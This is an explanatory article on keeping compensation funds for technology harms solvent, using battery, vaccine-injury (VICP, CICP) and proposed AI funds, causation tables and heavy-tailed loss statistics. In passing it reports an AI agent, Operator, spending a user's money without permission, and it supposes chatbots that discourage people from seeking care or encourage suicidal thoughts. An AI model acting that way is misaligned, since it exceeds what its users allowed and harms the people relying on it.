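# How to keep compensation funds for technology harms solvent when damages are hard to predict

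## What a compensation fund is and how it runs short

A compensation fund is a pool of money that a law or court order creates to pay people harmed by a defined activity. The money usually comes from the industry behind the activity, through a compulsory charge called a levy, although offenders or taxpayers finance some funds. Most funds are no-fault, which means claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless, but they must still show that they have an injury the fund covers and what caused it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a survey of ways to compensate people harmed by AI agents, describes two examples from the United States. A tax on coal finances payments to miners with black lung disease, and an industry-funded program has paid more than $4 billion for vaccine injuries since the 1980s.

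Legislators generally set the levy and the promised awards before anyone knows how many people will be hurt. If they underestimate that number, the fund runs short, and either the injured get less or somebody else pays more.

### A dollar's route through a fund

Suppose a country creates a fund for people injured in home-battery fires. Manufacturers sell 5 million batteries a year and owe a levy of $10 on each, so the fund collects $50 million a year. Households probably cover the levy by paying a little more for their batteries. Manufacturers pass the money to the tax office, which credits it to the fund, and a manager invests it in government bonds.

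Some months later a battery catches fire and burns a woman's hands. She sends in her medical records and the fire brigade's report. A claims officer checks that the fire began in a battery and that her burns are on the list of covered injuries, looks up the amount, and pays her. Over a year, 80 cents of each levy dollar go to awards like hers and 20 cents go to administration, which here includes staff, medical opinions and the premium for reinsurance (insurance the fund buys for itself). If an investigation later finds that the manufacturer ignored a known defect, the fund may sue the company and get back some of what it paid, which is called a recovery.

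Each year the fund has to satisfy a balance rule:

**opening balance + levies + investment income + recoveries + reinsurance payments + borrowing ≥ awards + administration + interest**

Borrowing here means new loans minus repayments of old ones. The closing balance becomes the next year's opening balance. In an ordinary year, the battery fund opens with $100 million and adds $50 million in levies, $4 million in investment income and $6 million in recoveries. It spends $40 million on awards and $10 million on administration, and closes with $110 million.

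The rule's weakness is that it applies to only one year at a time. A fund can meet it this year by borrowing, but repaying the loan makes the rule harder to meet later. A fund can also meet the rule every year for a decade while claims that have yet to be filed accumulate.

### Insolvency, lack of cash and underpayment

A fund is insolvent when its assets and expected income can't cover its present and expected awards and debts. The battery fund could already be insolvent, even with $110 million in the bank. Suppose smoke from battery fires causes a lung disease that takes fifteen years to appear, and the levy expires in four years. The remaining levies are worth about $180 million in today's money. If actuaries put future awards and costs at $420 million, the fund is $130 million short, even though it has run a surplus every year and has never missed a payment.

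A fund can run short of cash even when its long-run income will cover its claims. Suppose $130 million of awards fall due in March, but the next levy payment arrives in December. A nine-month loan solves this problem, whereas a loan to an insolvent fund only postpones the trouble and adds interest. During a crisis it can be hard to tell whether a fund is insolvent or only short of cash, because the answer depends on a forecast of claims, and the crisis has usually made that forecast uncertain.

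Underpayment means that awards fall short of what the fund was set up to pay, because administrators refuse, delay or cut claims. It makes the fund's accounts look healthier. If the battery fund's officers turned away half of all valid claims, awards would drop from $40 million to $20 million and the closing balance would rise from $110 million to $130 million. Delay also keeps the balance higher until the claims are paid, and the fund pays nothing to injured people who never hear of it.

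So a growing balance may mean that the levy raises ample money, or that hardly anyone receives compensation. To tell which, an outsider would need numbers that a balance sheet does not contain: how many people the activity injured, how many of them applied, how many the fund refused and why, and how long the rest waited. Because almost any fund can stay solvent by paying less, solvency alone is a poor test of a fund's design.

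### How a fund differs from a lawsuit and from insurance

Without a fund, the woman with the burned hands would have to sue. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) describes what that involves across legal systems. In a negligence case, she must prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove this, because the law ties responsibility to the source of danger. Either way, she must pass the "but for" test by showing that she would not have been hurt without the manufacturer's conduct or the risk it created. Courts then narrow liability further, commonly to types of harm that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

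A no-fault fund doesn't require proof that anyone was careless or, normally, that the harm was foreseeable, but it still has to establish what caused the harm. Haykel writes that such a scheme need only verify that a harm occurred and that it falls within a covered category, which understates the work. A category like "burns from a battery fire" includes a cause, so the fund has to check that a battery fire caused the burns.

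A manufacturer can buy private liability insurance, and the insurer pays what the manufacturer legally owes, up to the policy's limit and subject to its exclusions. The victim normally still has to win or settle a case against the manufacturer to be compensated.

The arrangements differ most when the company responsible goes bankrupt. A claimant who wins against a bankrupt company has to line up with its other creditors and may collect a few cents on the dollar. Insurance helps if the policy was in force, covers this kind of event, and still has money left after earlier claims. A fund can keep paying because its money came from the whole industry, so in effect the bankrupt company's competitors compensate its victims.

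Some legislators have tried to reduce the problem within ordinary liability law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is a product liability law that covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from whichever one still has money. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may, but need not, use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let a company that deploys an AI system ask for dismissal if the system's developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The deployer could still have to pay if the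 developer were insolvent.

A fund and a lawsuit can also work in sequence. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible parties cannot or will not, and then pursues those parties for the cost. Haykel likes this arrangement because it gets money to victims quickly and still holds polluters liable. But when a polluter goes bankrupt, the fund pays the victims and recovers little or nothing, so relying on recoveries exposes the fund's solvency to the same failures to pay that it was meant to cover.

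### Layers, caps, reinsurance and backstops

Large losses are usually too big for one payer, so designers divide them into layers, each covered by one payer. Suppose a faulty batch of batteries starts thousands of fires and produces $600 million of approved claims, on top of the fund's ordinary ones. The fund pays the first $100 million from its own balance, and its reinsurers pay the layer from $100 million to $250 million. The government has promised a backstop, which means it lends or pays once losses pass a set level. Here it lends the fund the money for the layer from $250 million to $500 million. At $500 million the fund reaches its cap, the legal limit on what it pays for one event. The claimants share that sum in proportion to their approved claims, so each receives about 83 cents per dollar claimed.

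| $ million | Ordinary year | Year of the faulty batch |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 100 | 110 |
| Levies | 50 | 50 |
| Investment income | 4 | 4 |
| Recoveries | 6 | 6 |
| Reinsurance payments | 0 | 150 |
| Borrowing | 0 | 250 |
| Awards | 40 | 540 |
| Administration | 10 | 10 |
| Interest | 0 | 10 |
| **Closing balance** | **110** | **10** |

The fund has satisfied the balance rule but is in serious trouble. It has $10 million in hand and owes the government $250 million. The levy only just covers ordinary awards and administration, so nothing is left to repay the loan, and interest at 4 percent takes a fifth of the levy every year. The fund never has to repay the reinsurers' $150 million, but it does have to repay the government, so future battery buyers will pay for this year's fires unless the government forgives the debt. Because of the cap, the people who were burned bear the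 last $100 million of loss.

### Why AI raises the question

Failures of AI systems are often harder to trace than those of a battery, which at least leaves a burned-out cell as physical evidence. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that liability law assumes stable technology, traceable causes and identifiable human decisions. Tran argues that opaque, adaptive systems built by many parties undermine all these assumptions, which puts claimants at a disadvantage. Erdélyi and Erdélyi add that some machine-learning systems behave in ways that are not legally foreseeable, so a victim might prove what caused the harm and still lose the case.

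The EU directive partly addresses the problem of proof. A court must presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can then rebut the presumption. But only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property or data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent wiped a small firm's records, the firm would have to seek compensation another way.

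Responsibility is also spread over several companies. One firm trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a user gives the instructions. Tran's example is a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Liability is unsettled within the United States too. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents, while the Trump administration was relying on existing liability law rather than new safety rules.

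A user's own fault can defeat a claim. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without permission, after Fowler had logged it into a grocery account that held his payment details. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, Haykel notes, a plaintiff who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing. This rule would matter far more if an agent lost someone's savings than it does for a small purchase.

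A fund can also run short because many businesses can build on the same model, so one defect can injure customers of all of them at about the same time. Insurers call these correlated losses. A fund can budget for ordinary battery fires because they happen more or less independently and their yearly total stays fairly steady, but claims that share a cause arrive together. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, forecasts in support of its model liability bill that a single failure of a frontier system could do more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. The incidents that Haykel collects are mostly small (a misquoted airline fare, an invented customer-service policy), and Haykel sets catastrophic harm aside. Neither kind of harm has a claims record from which to set a levy, and Haykel warns that without one a fund may collect too little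 or charge the industry too much.

Tran points to nuclear accidents as a model for covering the largest losses. Private insurers cover part of the damage, and the state sometimes acts as reinsurer of last resort. Tran is unsure whether this model applies to AI. Governments can defend spending public money on vaccine injuries because vaccination benefits everyone, but it is less obvious why taxpayers should underwrite a private AI company's risks.

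### The state of the law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a general compensation fund for AI harms as of early December 2026. Taiwan has come closest. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), its AI Basic Act requires the government to establish "mechanisms for remedies, compensation, or insurance" for high-risk AI. Either a fund or compulsory insurance would satisfy that wording. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official overview, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, mentions neither in its list of upcoming tasks.

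Legislators elsewhere have worked on who can be sued. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, printed in Viet Nam News and in force since 1 March 2026, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate victims even if it followed every rule, except in cases of force majeure or harm that victims intentionally brought on themselves. No fund pays victims if the deployer cannot. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their cases, on 6 October 2025. A year later the idea was being debated again, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gap left by the withdrawal.

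In the US Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). None of the enacted state AI laws that the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed in August has a title that suggests a compensation fund. A Virginia bill includes a FAIR AI Enforcement Fund, but the money would go to enforcement, not victims, and in February a state Senate committee postponed the bill to the next session (VPAP, *Fostering Access, Innovation, and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026).

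Compensation funds for AI harm exist only in academic proposals. In 2019, Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggested "AI guarantee schemes", financed at least partly by the industry and modelled on the schemes that protect customers of failed financial firms. The AI schemes would pay people whose lawsuits were hopeless or too expensive to bring. In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran later argued for a no-fault scheme with state backing.

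## Deciding which injuries qualify and what each pays

Anyone who drafts such a scheme for AI has to decide which injuries it covers before setting a levy, because eligibility rules largely determine what the fund will cost. A simple product gives the yearly bill:

**awards = people with a listed injury × share who apply × share accepted × average award**

Suppose 2,000 people a year suffer burns from battery fires. Half of them apply to the battery fund, which accepts 80 percent of applications and pays an average award of $50,000. This gives the $40 million of awards in an ordinary year. Now legislators add asthma to the list of covered injuries, because battery smoke might cause it. Some 20,000 people a year develop asthma in homes that have a battery, nearly all of them for other reasons. If 5 percent of them apply and win the same average award, the fund pays another $50 million, and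 its total awards come to almost twice its levy. Awards rise this much even though batteries are no more dangerous, because asthma is common and the fund now pays many people who would have fallen ill anyway.

### How the VICP pays claims

The US government runs two programs for vaccine injuries, with very different rules. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines. Its central document, the Vaccine Injury Table, covers 16 types of vaccine and 14 injuries, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a comparison by the health policy research organization KFF. For each injury, the table gives a period within which the first symptom must appear.

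To seek compensation for a child who has a seizure after a measles, mumps and rubella shot, parents file a petition and medical records with the US Court of Federal Claims. Staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the program, review the records, and the Justice Department files the government's position. One of eight special masters, who work much as judges do, then decides the case. The special master presumes that the vaccine caused the illness if the seizure came five to 15 days after the shot and the illness meets the rest of the table's definition of encephalopathy (a broad category of brain injury). The government can defeat the presumption by proving another cause, such as a stroke.

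If the seizure came on day 25, the parents have to prove causation themselves, on the balance of probabilities. Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) explains the test, which comes from the court case *Althen*. The parents need a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between the shot and the first symptom.

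The US vaccine injury fund pays medical expenses and lost wages without an overall limit. Rizek (2025) told the program's advisory commission in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* that the fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress set both sums in the 1980s and never indexed them, so they have lost about two-thirds of their value to inflation. The fund normally pays the claimant's lawyers too, even if the claim fails.

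### Why the VICP has a surplus

An excise tax finances the program. The tax is $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot carries $2.25. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) shows that manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines from 2006 to 2024, and that the fund paid about $3.7 billion in awards and legal fees in those fiscal years. Those payments come to roughly 66 cents a dose, which is less than the tax of at least 75 cents. The program compensated about two people per million doses.

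The fund's balance had reached $4.7 billion by the end of November 2025, but its yearly margin is thin. According to KFF, the vaccine tax raised $131 million in fiscal 2025 and investments of past surpluses earned $169 million, while the program spent $314 million. Without another $63 million in refunds, the fund would have run a small deficit.

Adding injuries to the table may bring more claims without raising total compensation. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added shoulder injuries caused by the injection itself. Petitions averaged 466 a year in the decade to 2014 and 1,238 a year from 2015 to 2025, and KFF tentatively links the increase to the wider table. Yet the amount paid to petitioners fell from $252 million for 706 awards in fiscal 2017 to $143 million for 1,037 awards in fiscal 2025, probably because shoulder injuries are cheap to compensate. Legal costs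 rose from 11 to 31 percent of the fund's outlays over the same period.

The program is also slow. Congress told special masters to decide within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. About 3,400 petitions were pending on 1 August 2026, more than two and a half years' work at the 2025 pace. The law allows no more than eight special masters, however large the fund's balance grows. Delay weakens the protection that manufacturers got in return for the tax, because a petitioner may withdraw after 240 days and sue. The Congressional Research Service reports that one attorney started and then withdrew about 320 cases, many of them apparently so that the petitioners could sue over the HPV vaccine Gardasil.

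### Why the CICP has paid so few people

Congress created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) in 2005 to compensate injuries from vaccines, drugs and other products used in declared public health emergencies. It has no levy and depends on yearly appropriations. HRSA staff decide claims without judges or hearings.

A claimant must show with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Showing that the injury followed the shot is not enough. The program has injury tables for a few emergencies, including smallpox and pandemic influenza, but had none for COVID-19, which accounts for 96 percent of its claims. HHS has since proposed a rule to add COVID-19 injuries, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure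 injuries to federal compensation program*.

| | VICP | CICP |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $0.75 tax per disease per dose | Yearly appropriations |
| Who decides | Special masters; courts hear appeals | HRSA staff; internal review only |
| Proof | Presumption for table injuries; otherwise more likely than not | Compelling evidence of direct causation, unless a table applies |
| Deadline | Three years from first symptom | One year from use of the product |
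| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Normally paid | Not paid |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims accepted | 13,310 | 149 |

The VICP counts are as of 1 August 2026, and the CICP counts are as of 1 June 2026. Of the 149 people whose claims the CICP accepted, 90 had received money, 45 were waiting for HRSA to determine their benefits, and 14 had no expenses that the program covers. When KFF counted 81 CICP payments earlier in 2026, about three-quarters were under $10,000. The 81 payments totaled just over $13 million, including a single payment of $5.9 million.

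The strict standard of proof explains only part of the low acceptance rate. Of the 7,855 claims that HRSA denied, 73 percent failed because medical records never arrived (3,081) or the claimant missed the deadline (2,673). HRSA decided only about 1,800 claims on the medical evidence, and it accepted 8 percent of those. A lawyer would probably have helped many claimants file on time and collect their records, but the program doesn't pay for one.

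HRSA has accepted a smaller share of claims as it has worked through the backlog. GAO's *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that HRSA had ruled 92 claims eligible in 3,483 decisions by June 2024. Over the next two years, HRSA made about 4,500 more decisions and accepted 57 claims.

Nobody knows how many of the refused claimants were injured by a covered product. The VICP's 50 percent acceptance rate is a poor benchmark because that program covers different vaccines, and about 60 percent of its compensation comes from settlements in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. But the CICP has turned away thousands of people over missing records and missed deadlines, and some of them almost certainly deserved compensation. Most can't sue the manufacturer instead, because the law that created the CICP also gave manufacturers immunity.

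The VICP could afford easier rules for claimants because it taxes hundreds of millions of vaccine doses a year and the injuries it lists are mostly rare. The CICP has no such income, and Congress designed it for emergencies smaller than the COVID-19 pandemic, in which Americans received more than 670 million vaccine doses.

### The 2026 reform bill

In July 2026 Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill to update the VICP and open it to COVID-19 claims, after earlier reform bills did not advance. Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026) lists long delays and outdated limits among the reasons for the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would raise the vaccine tax from $0.75 to $2.20. It would also raise the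 death payment and the limit on pain and suffering to $600,000 each, which is still worth less than $250,000 was in 1986. Petitioners would have five years to file, and the court would have at least ten special masters.

The added tax revenue looks sufficient to cover the higher limits. If the number of doses taxed stayed at its fiscal 2025 level, the higher rate would raise about $250 million more a year. The higher limits would add at most $350,000 to an award, and few awards would grow by that much, since petitioners received an average of $138,000 in fiscal 2025.

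COVID-19 claims would add a one-off cost. The CICP has received 11,055 claims over COVID-19 vaccines. If every claimant refiled with the VICP and 77 percent won average awards, in line with its recent success rate, the fund would owe about $1.2 billion, or a quarter of its balance. The cost could be higher if the injuries are worse than average or if people who never filed with the CICP come forward. Staffing would be a tighter constraint than money, because deciding 11,055 claims would take more than eight years at the 2025 pace.

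### What adding autism would cost

HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wants the VICP to cover more conditions, including autism. No scientific evidence has linked autism to childhood vaccines, and the program's own review in the 2000s found no causal relationship. A widely repeated estimate puts the cost of adding autism at almost $100 billion at first and about $30 billion a year afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *VICP works. That's why trial lawyers want to destroy it* (2026) attributes the figures to "a recent study", and KFF Health News attributed one of the inputs, a backlog of 48,000 children, to "federal estimates".

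They all come from a law review article by Peter Grossi, who teaches law and formerly defended drug companies as a partner at Arnold & Porter, according to the legal blogger Bexis. Grossi summarized the arithmetic in The Regulatory Review's *Adding Autism Claims to the VICP Would Likely Destroy It* (2025). It counts only "profound" autism, in which a child speaks little or not at all or has a very low IQ:

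- 3.7 million births a year × 93 percent vaccinated × 0.46 percent with profound autism ≈ 16,000 children a year
- 16,000 children × $2 million each = $32 billion a year
- three years of past cases that are still within the filing deadline = 48,000 children, or $96 billion

The 0.46 percent comes from federal data, but Grossi calculated the 48,000 by multiplication. Grossi added in *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the backlog would cost $250 billion if the court applied the Vaccine Act's eight-year lookback.

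The weakest assumption is that every child with the condition applies and wins. A real table entry would contain conditions, and if HHS kept the present onset periods for encephalopathy, most autistic children would not qualify because autism usually appears slowly. HHS might relax those periods, though. Grossi has proposed measuring the effect of a change to the table by having HHS check the medical records of about 750 profoundly autistic eight-year-olds with a history of seizures and count how many would qualify under each draft.

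The other inputs are uncertain too. The prevalence figure comes from 2016 data in *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Children With Profound Autism*. The Transmitter's *Profound autism* reports that a newer definition used in a CDC study gives a lower figure. The $2 million award is based on past settlements for brain injuries, including one of more than $1.5 million for Hannah Poling. A separate estimate in the Left Brain Right Brain blog post *How RFK Jr could add $100B a year to the debt* (2025) ranges from $17 billion to about $100 billion a year.

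The conclusion that the fund would fail is much more certain than the $100 billion figure. The fund's $4.7 billion balance, built up over forty years of surpluses, would pay for 2,350 awards of $2 million, which is 5 percent of Grossi's three-year backlog or about 2 percent of the eight-year one. If the prevalence and the average award were both half as large, the money would still run out once a fifth of the smaller three-year backlog succeeded. The fund would then earn no interest. The tax, which raised $131 million in fiscal 2025, would pay for about 130 awards of $1 million a year if the fund paid for nothing else, while as many as 8,000 new cases could arrive each year. The law allows awards only from the trust fund, so one badly chosen entry in the table could force Congress to add money or let payments stop.

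### What AI claimants would have to show

Academic proposals for AI funds differ in which injuries they would cover. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's guarantee schemes would back up the courts, so their cost would depend on liability law. If a ruling made developers harder to sue, more people would claim from the schemes. Tran's 2025 no-fault scheme is meant for regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators let companies test new systems under supervision. Sandboxes are easier to budget for because the organizers can count the systems and their users and can stop a trial that goes wrong. But most people harmed by AI would be harmed outside a sandbox, so the scheme would not cover them.

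Both kinds of fund would still need a rule about causation. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about chest pain. The chatbot attributes the pain to heartburn, he stays at home for eight hours, and a heart attack damages his heart. The saved conversation proves what he asked and what the chatbot answered, and hospital records prove that he had a heart attack and when he arrived. It is harder to prove that he would have gone to hospital sooner without that answer, or how much of the damage the delay caused.

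A table could settle both points by presumption. It might list heart attack and stroke, require a conversation in which the chatbot advised against seeking care, and allow at most 72 hours between that advice and arrival at the hospital. The fund would then pay a fixed sum for the delay. Someone whose cancer a chatbot had dismissed six months earlier would fall outside the table and would need an expert to say how far the tumor had grown since then.

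Chatbot use shortly before a suicide is very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. If a country had 10,000 suicides a year, and 30 percent of those who died had used a chatbot in their last month simply because chatbots are common, a table entry based on use alone would make 3,000 families eligible each year. At the VICP's death payment of $250,000, that would cost $750 million a year, even if chatbots had contributed to none of the deaths.

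An entry based on the content of the conversations would be much narrower. The family would have to show that the person had disclosed suicidal thoughts and that the chatbot had encouraged them or discouraged the person from seeking help. Such evidence could satisfy *Althen*'s requirement of a logical sequence, even if illness or bereavement also played a part, but few families could meet the CICP's standard of direct causation, since a suicide seldom has a single cause. The developer may hold the only copy of the conversations, so the fund would need the power to demand them, and perhaps a presumption in the family's favor if the developer had deleted them.

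Cyber intrusions raise a different difficulty, which is showing that AI was involved. If an AI agent breaks into a clinic's network and wipes its patient records, the clinic can prove the break-in and price the loss, but it may be unable to show that an AI agent did it rather than a human hacker or ordinary malware. The best evidence is in the agent's logs, and the agent's operator may be unknown or may not have kept any. Because the whole industry finances the fund, the clinic might not have to identify the developer. But if the fund stopped requiring claimants to show that AI was involved, it would be insuring against computer crime in general.

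Legislators would also have to decide whether the fund pays when a criminal told the agent to break in. If it does, the levy may have to cover a large share of all losses from hacking. If it doesn't, the clinic has to prove what instructions a stranger gave the agent. The fund could save money by accepting claims only from individuals, as the EU's product liability directive does, but then the clinic would get nothing.

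### How loose the causation rule should be

Critics of generous rules object that a fund that pays doubtful claims will attract an unlimited number of them, and the autism arithmetic shows how this could happen with a common condition. The program's experience with actual autism petitions is more reassuring. Special masters dismissed 4,342 petitions in fiscal 2011 and 2012, a spike caused by rejected autism claims, but the fund paid only about $14 million in legal fees on dismissed cases in those two years. The autism petitions did take a lot of time. Petitions filed from 1999 onward took five and a half years on average, or three and a half excluding those involving autism, according to a 2014 audit cited by the Congressional Research Service.

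Defenders of generous rules reply that strict ones defeat the purpose of a fund. People turn to a fund because they cannot prove their case in court, and in AI cases they often lack proof of causation rather than of carelessness. A no-fault fund that demanded conclusive proof of causation would relieve them of proving carelessness but leave them with the harder task. The CICP accepted 149 of the 8,004 claims it decided, which suggests how such a fund might perform, although it refused most of the others because of its deadline and paperwork requirements.

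The danger of a loose rule depends mainly on how common the injury is without the product. Few people develop a sudden shoulder injury at an injection site without having had an injection, so the VICP can presume causation there and pay for few injuries that vaccination didn't cause. A recorded conversation in which a chatbot tells a heart attack patient to stay at home is similarly specific. Depression, job loss and data theft are all common without AI, and presuming causation from timing for any of them would bankrupt the fund. Claimants would have to show a sequence of events connecting the AI system to these harms, and some people with valid claims would be unable to do so.

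An AI fund would have less evidence for drawing these lines. The VICP's advisers can consult controlled studies and National Academy of Medicine reviews, but an AI fund's first table would rest largely on judgment and need frequent correction. HHS last made a major revision to the vaccine table in 2017, and revisions that infrequent would not suit products that change every few months.

Revising the table faster risks adding injuries before there is money to pay for them. In the VICP, the health secretary can add an injury by regulation, but only Congress can raise the tax that funds compensation. A law creating an AI fund could avoid this problem by barring any new entry in the table until the levy had risen to cover its estimated cost.

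## Estimating losses when past averages mislead

The cost of a new entry is easiest to estimate when claims are similar from year to year. The VICP can budget from its own history because it pays many unrelated claims, and no single award changes the total much. By contrast, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) attributes nearly 60 percent of the total cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 to the Fukushima disaster of 2011. An average calculated in 2010 would have been less than half of one calculated a year later.

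Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up much of the total. A fund's past average will usually underestimate such losses, because most records are too short to include the most extreme events.

### The Pareto tail

Statisticians often describe heavy-tailed losses with the Pareto distribution, which gives the probability that an event costs more than x:

**P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above m**

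Here X is the event's cost, m is the smallest cost the formula covers, and α is the tail index, which measures how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare. Suppose a fund covers AI accidents that cost at least $10 million each. If α is 1.5, one accident in 1,000 costs more than $1 billion. If α is 1, one in 100 does, and if α is 0.7, about one in 25 does.

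The mean cost of an accident is the sum, over every dollar, of the probability that the fund has to pay that dollar. For example, the fund pays the twenty-millionth dollar only if the accident costs at least $20 million. At α = 1, half of all accidents do, so that dollar costs the fund 50 cents on average.

At α = 1, the dollars between $10 million and $100 million add $23 million to the mean. The dollars between $100 million and $1 billion add another $23 million, because there are ten times as many of them and the fund is a tenth as likely to pay each one. Every further tenfold step adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. The mean is also infinite if α is below 1, because each step adds more than the last. If α is above 1, each step adds less and the mean is finite. At α = 1.5, it is $30 million.

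The variance measures how widely losses scatter around the mean. It depends on the average squared loss, which is the sum of 2x times the probability of a loss exceeding x. Because of the factor of x, the sum is finite only if that probability falls faster than 1/x², so the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. When α is between 1 and 2, losses have a true average, but a single bad year can push the fund's measured average far from it.

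In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) defend models in which the expected loss is infinite, arguing that they often fit real losses better than the alternatives. Under such a model, the average of recorded losses is always finite, but it doesn't settle down as the record grows. Real losses do have a ceiling, since nobody can lose an infinite amount of money, but it may be so far above any recorded loss that a fund can't infer it from its data.

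### How a cap changes the estimate

The expected loss in a layer from a to b is the sum of the probabilities for the dollars in that band:

**expected loss in the layer = ∫ P(X > x) dx, from a to b**

For a Pareto tail with a ≥ m, the integral is m^α × (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α)) / (1−α), or m × ln(b/a) when α is 1. For example, the layer from $100 million to $1 billion has an expected loss of $4 million per accident at α = 1.5, $23 million at α = 1 and $66 million at α = 0.7.

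A fund that pays every loss from the first dollar up to a cap also pays the first $10 million of each accident with certainty. At α = 1 and a cap of $1 billion, its expected payout is therefore 10 + 10 × ln(100), or $56 million. The same calculation for other caps and tail indexes gives:

| Cap per event | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $28 million | $56 million | $109 million |
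| $10 billion | $29 million | $79 million | $241 million |
| $100 billion | $30 million | $102 million | $505 million |

The cap makes the expected payout finite in every case, but it still depends heavily on α. If α is 1.5, raising the cap from $1 billion to $100 billion adds only about $2 million to the expected payout per accident, so a designer could promise victims far more at little extra cost. If α is 0.7, the same change raises the expected payout nearly fivefold. A designer who sets a $100 billion cap assuming that α is 1 will collect about a fifth of what the fund needs if α is actually 0.7.

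The fund may take a long time to discover such a mistake. At α = 0.7, half of all accidents cost less than $27 million, and 94 percent cost less than the $505 million average. With one accident a year, the fund has a two-in-three chance of avoiding a billion-dollar loss in its first decade, but the portion of losses above $1 billion makes up 78 percent of its expected payout. In a decade without such a loss, a fund with the right levy would look badly overfunded for most of the period, and the companies paying the levy would have ten years of data to support a request for a cut.

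### Tails measured for nuclear accidents and cyber losses

Several researchers have fitted Pareto tails to real losses. Wheatley and colleagues did so for nuclear accidents, counting cleanup, evacuation, lost property, fines and $6 million for each death. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2023) later estimated the tail from a larger set of accidents. For cyber losses, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) counted the identities stolen in each data breach, while *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) and *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used costs in dollars.

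| Source | Sample | Method | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues | 59 nuclear accidents since 1980 that cost over $20 million | Maximum likelihood | About 0.55 |
| Klar | 216 nuclear accidents, 125 of them above $10 million | Pareto tail plot | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 data breaches, 2000–2008; tail above about 70,000 identities | Maximum likelihood | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
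| Eling and Wirfs | Cyber cases from an operational-risk database | Peaks over threshold | 0.6 to 0.7, as cited by Chen and Wang |
| Eling and colleagues | 5,789 cyber losses in one database and 2,123 in another | Hill and rank-size estimators | 1 or less in most cases |

The maximum likelihood estimate of α is the value that makes the observed losses most probable. The peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve only to losses above a high threshold, so that thousands of small losses don't determine the shape of the tail.

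Nearly all these estimates are below 1, where the mean is infinite and the expected cost depends mainly on the choice of cap. Wheatley and colleagues calculated this effect for nuclear power, with about one accident a year costing more than $20 million. Average yearly damage would be about $1.5 billion if no accident could cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident were ten times as costly. A fund capped at either level would have a higher expected payout, because it would still owe the full cap for larger accidents, which are ruled out in these figures.

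The nuclear data also show how typical claims can mislead a fund's managers. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the distribution became heavier. A fund that judged its risk by the median would have concluded that nuclear power had become much cheaper to insure. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, although better reporting of small accidents could also have lowered the median.

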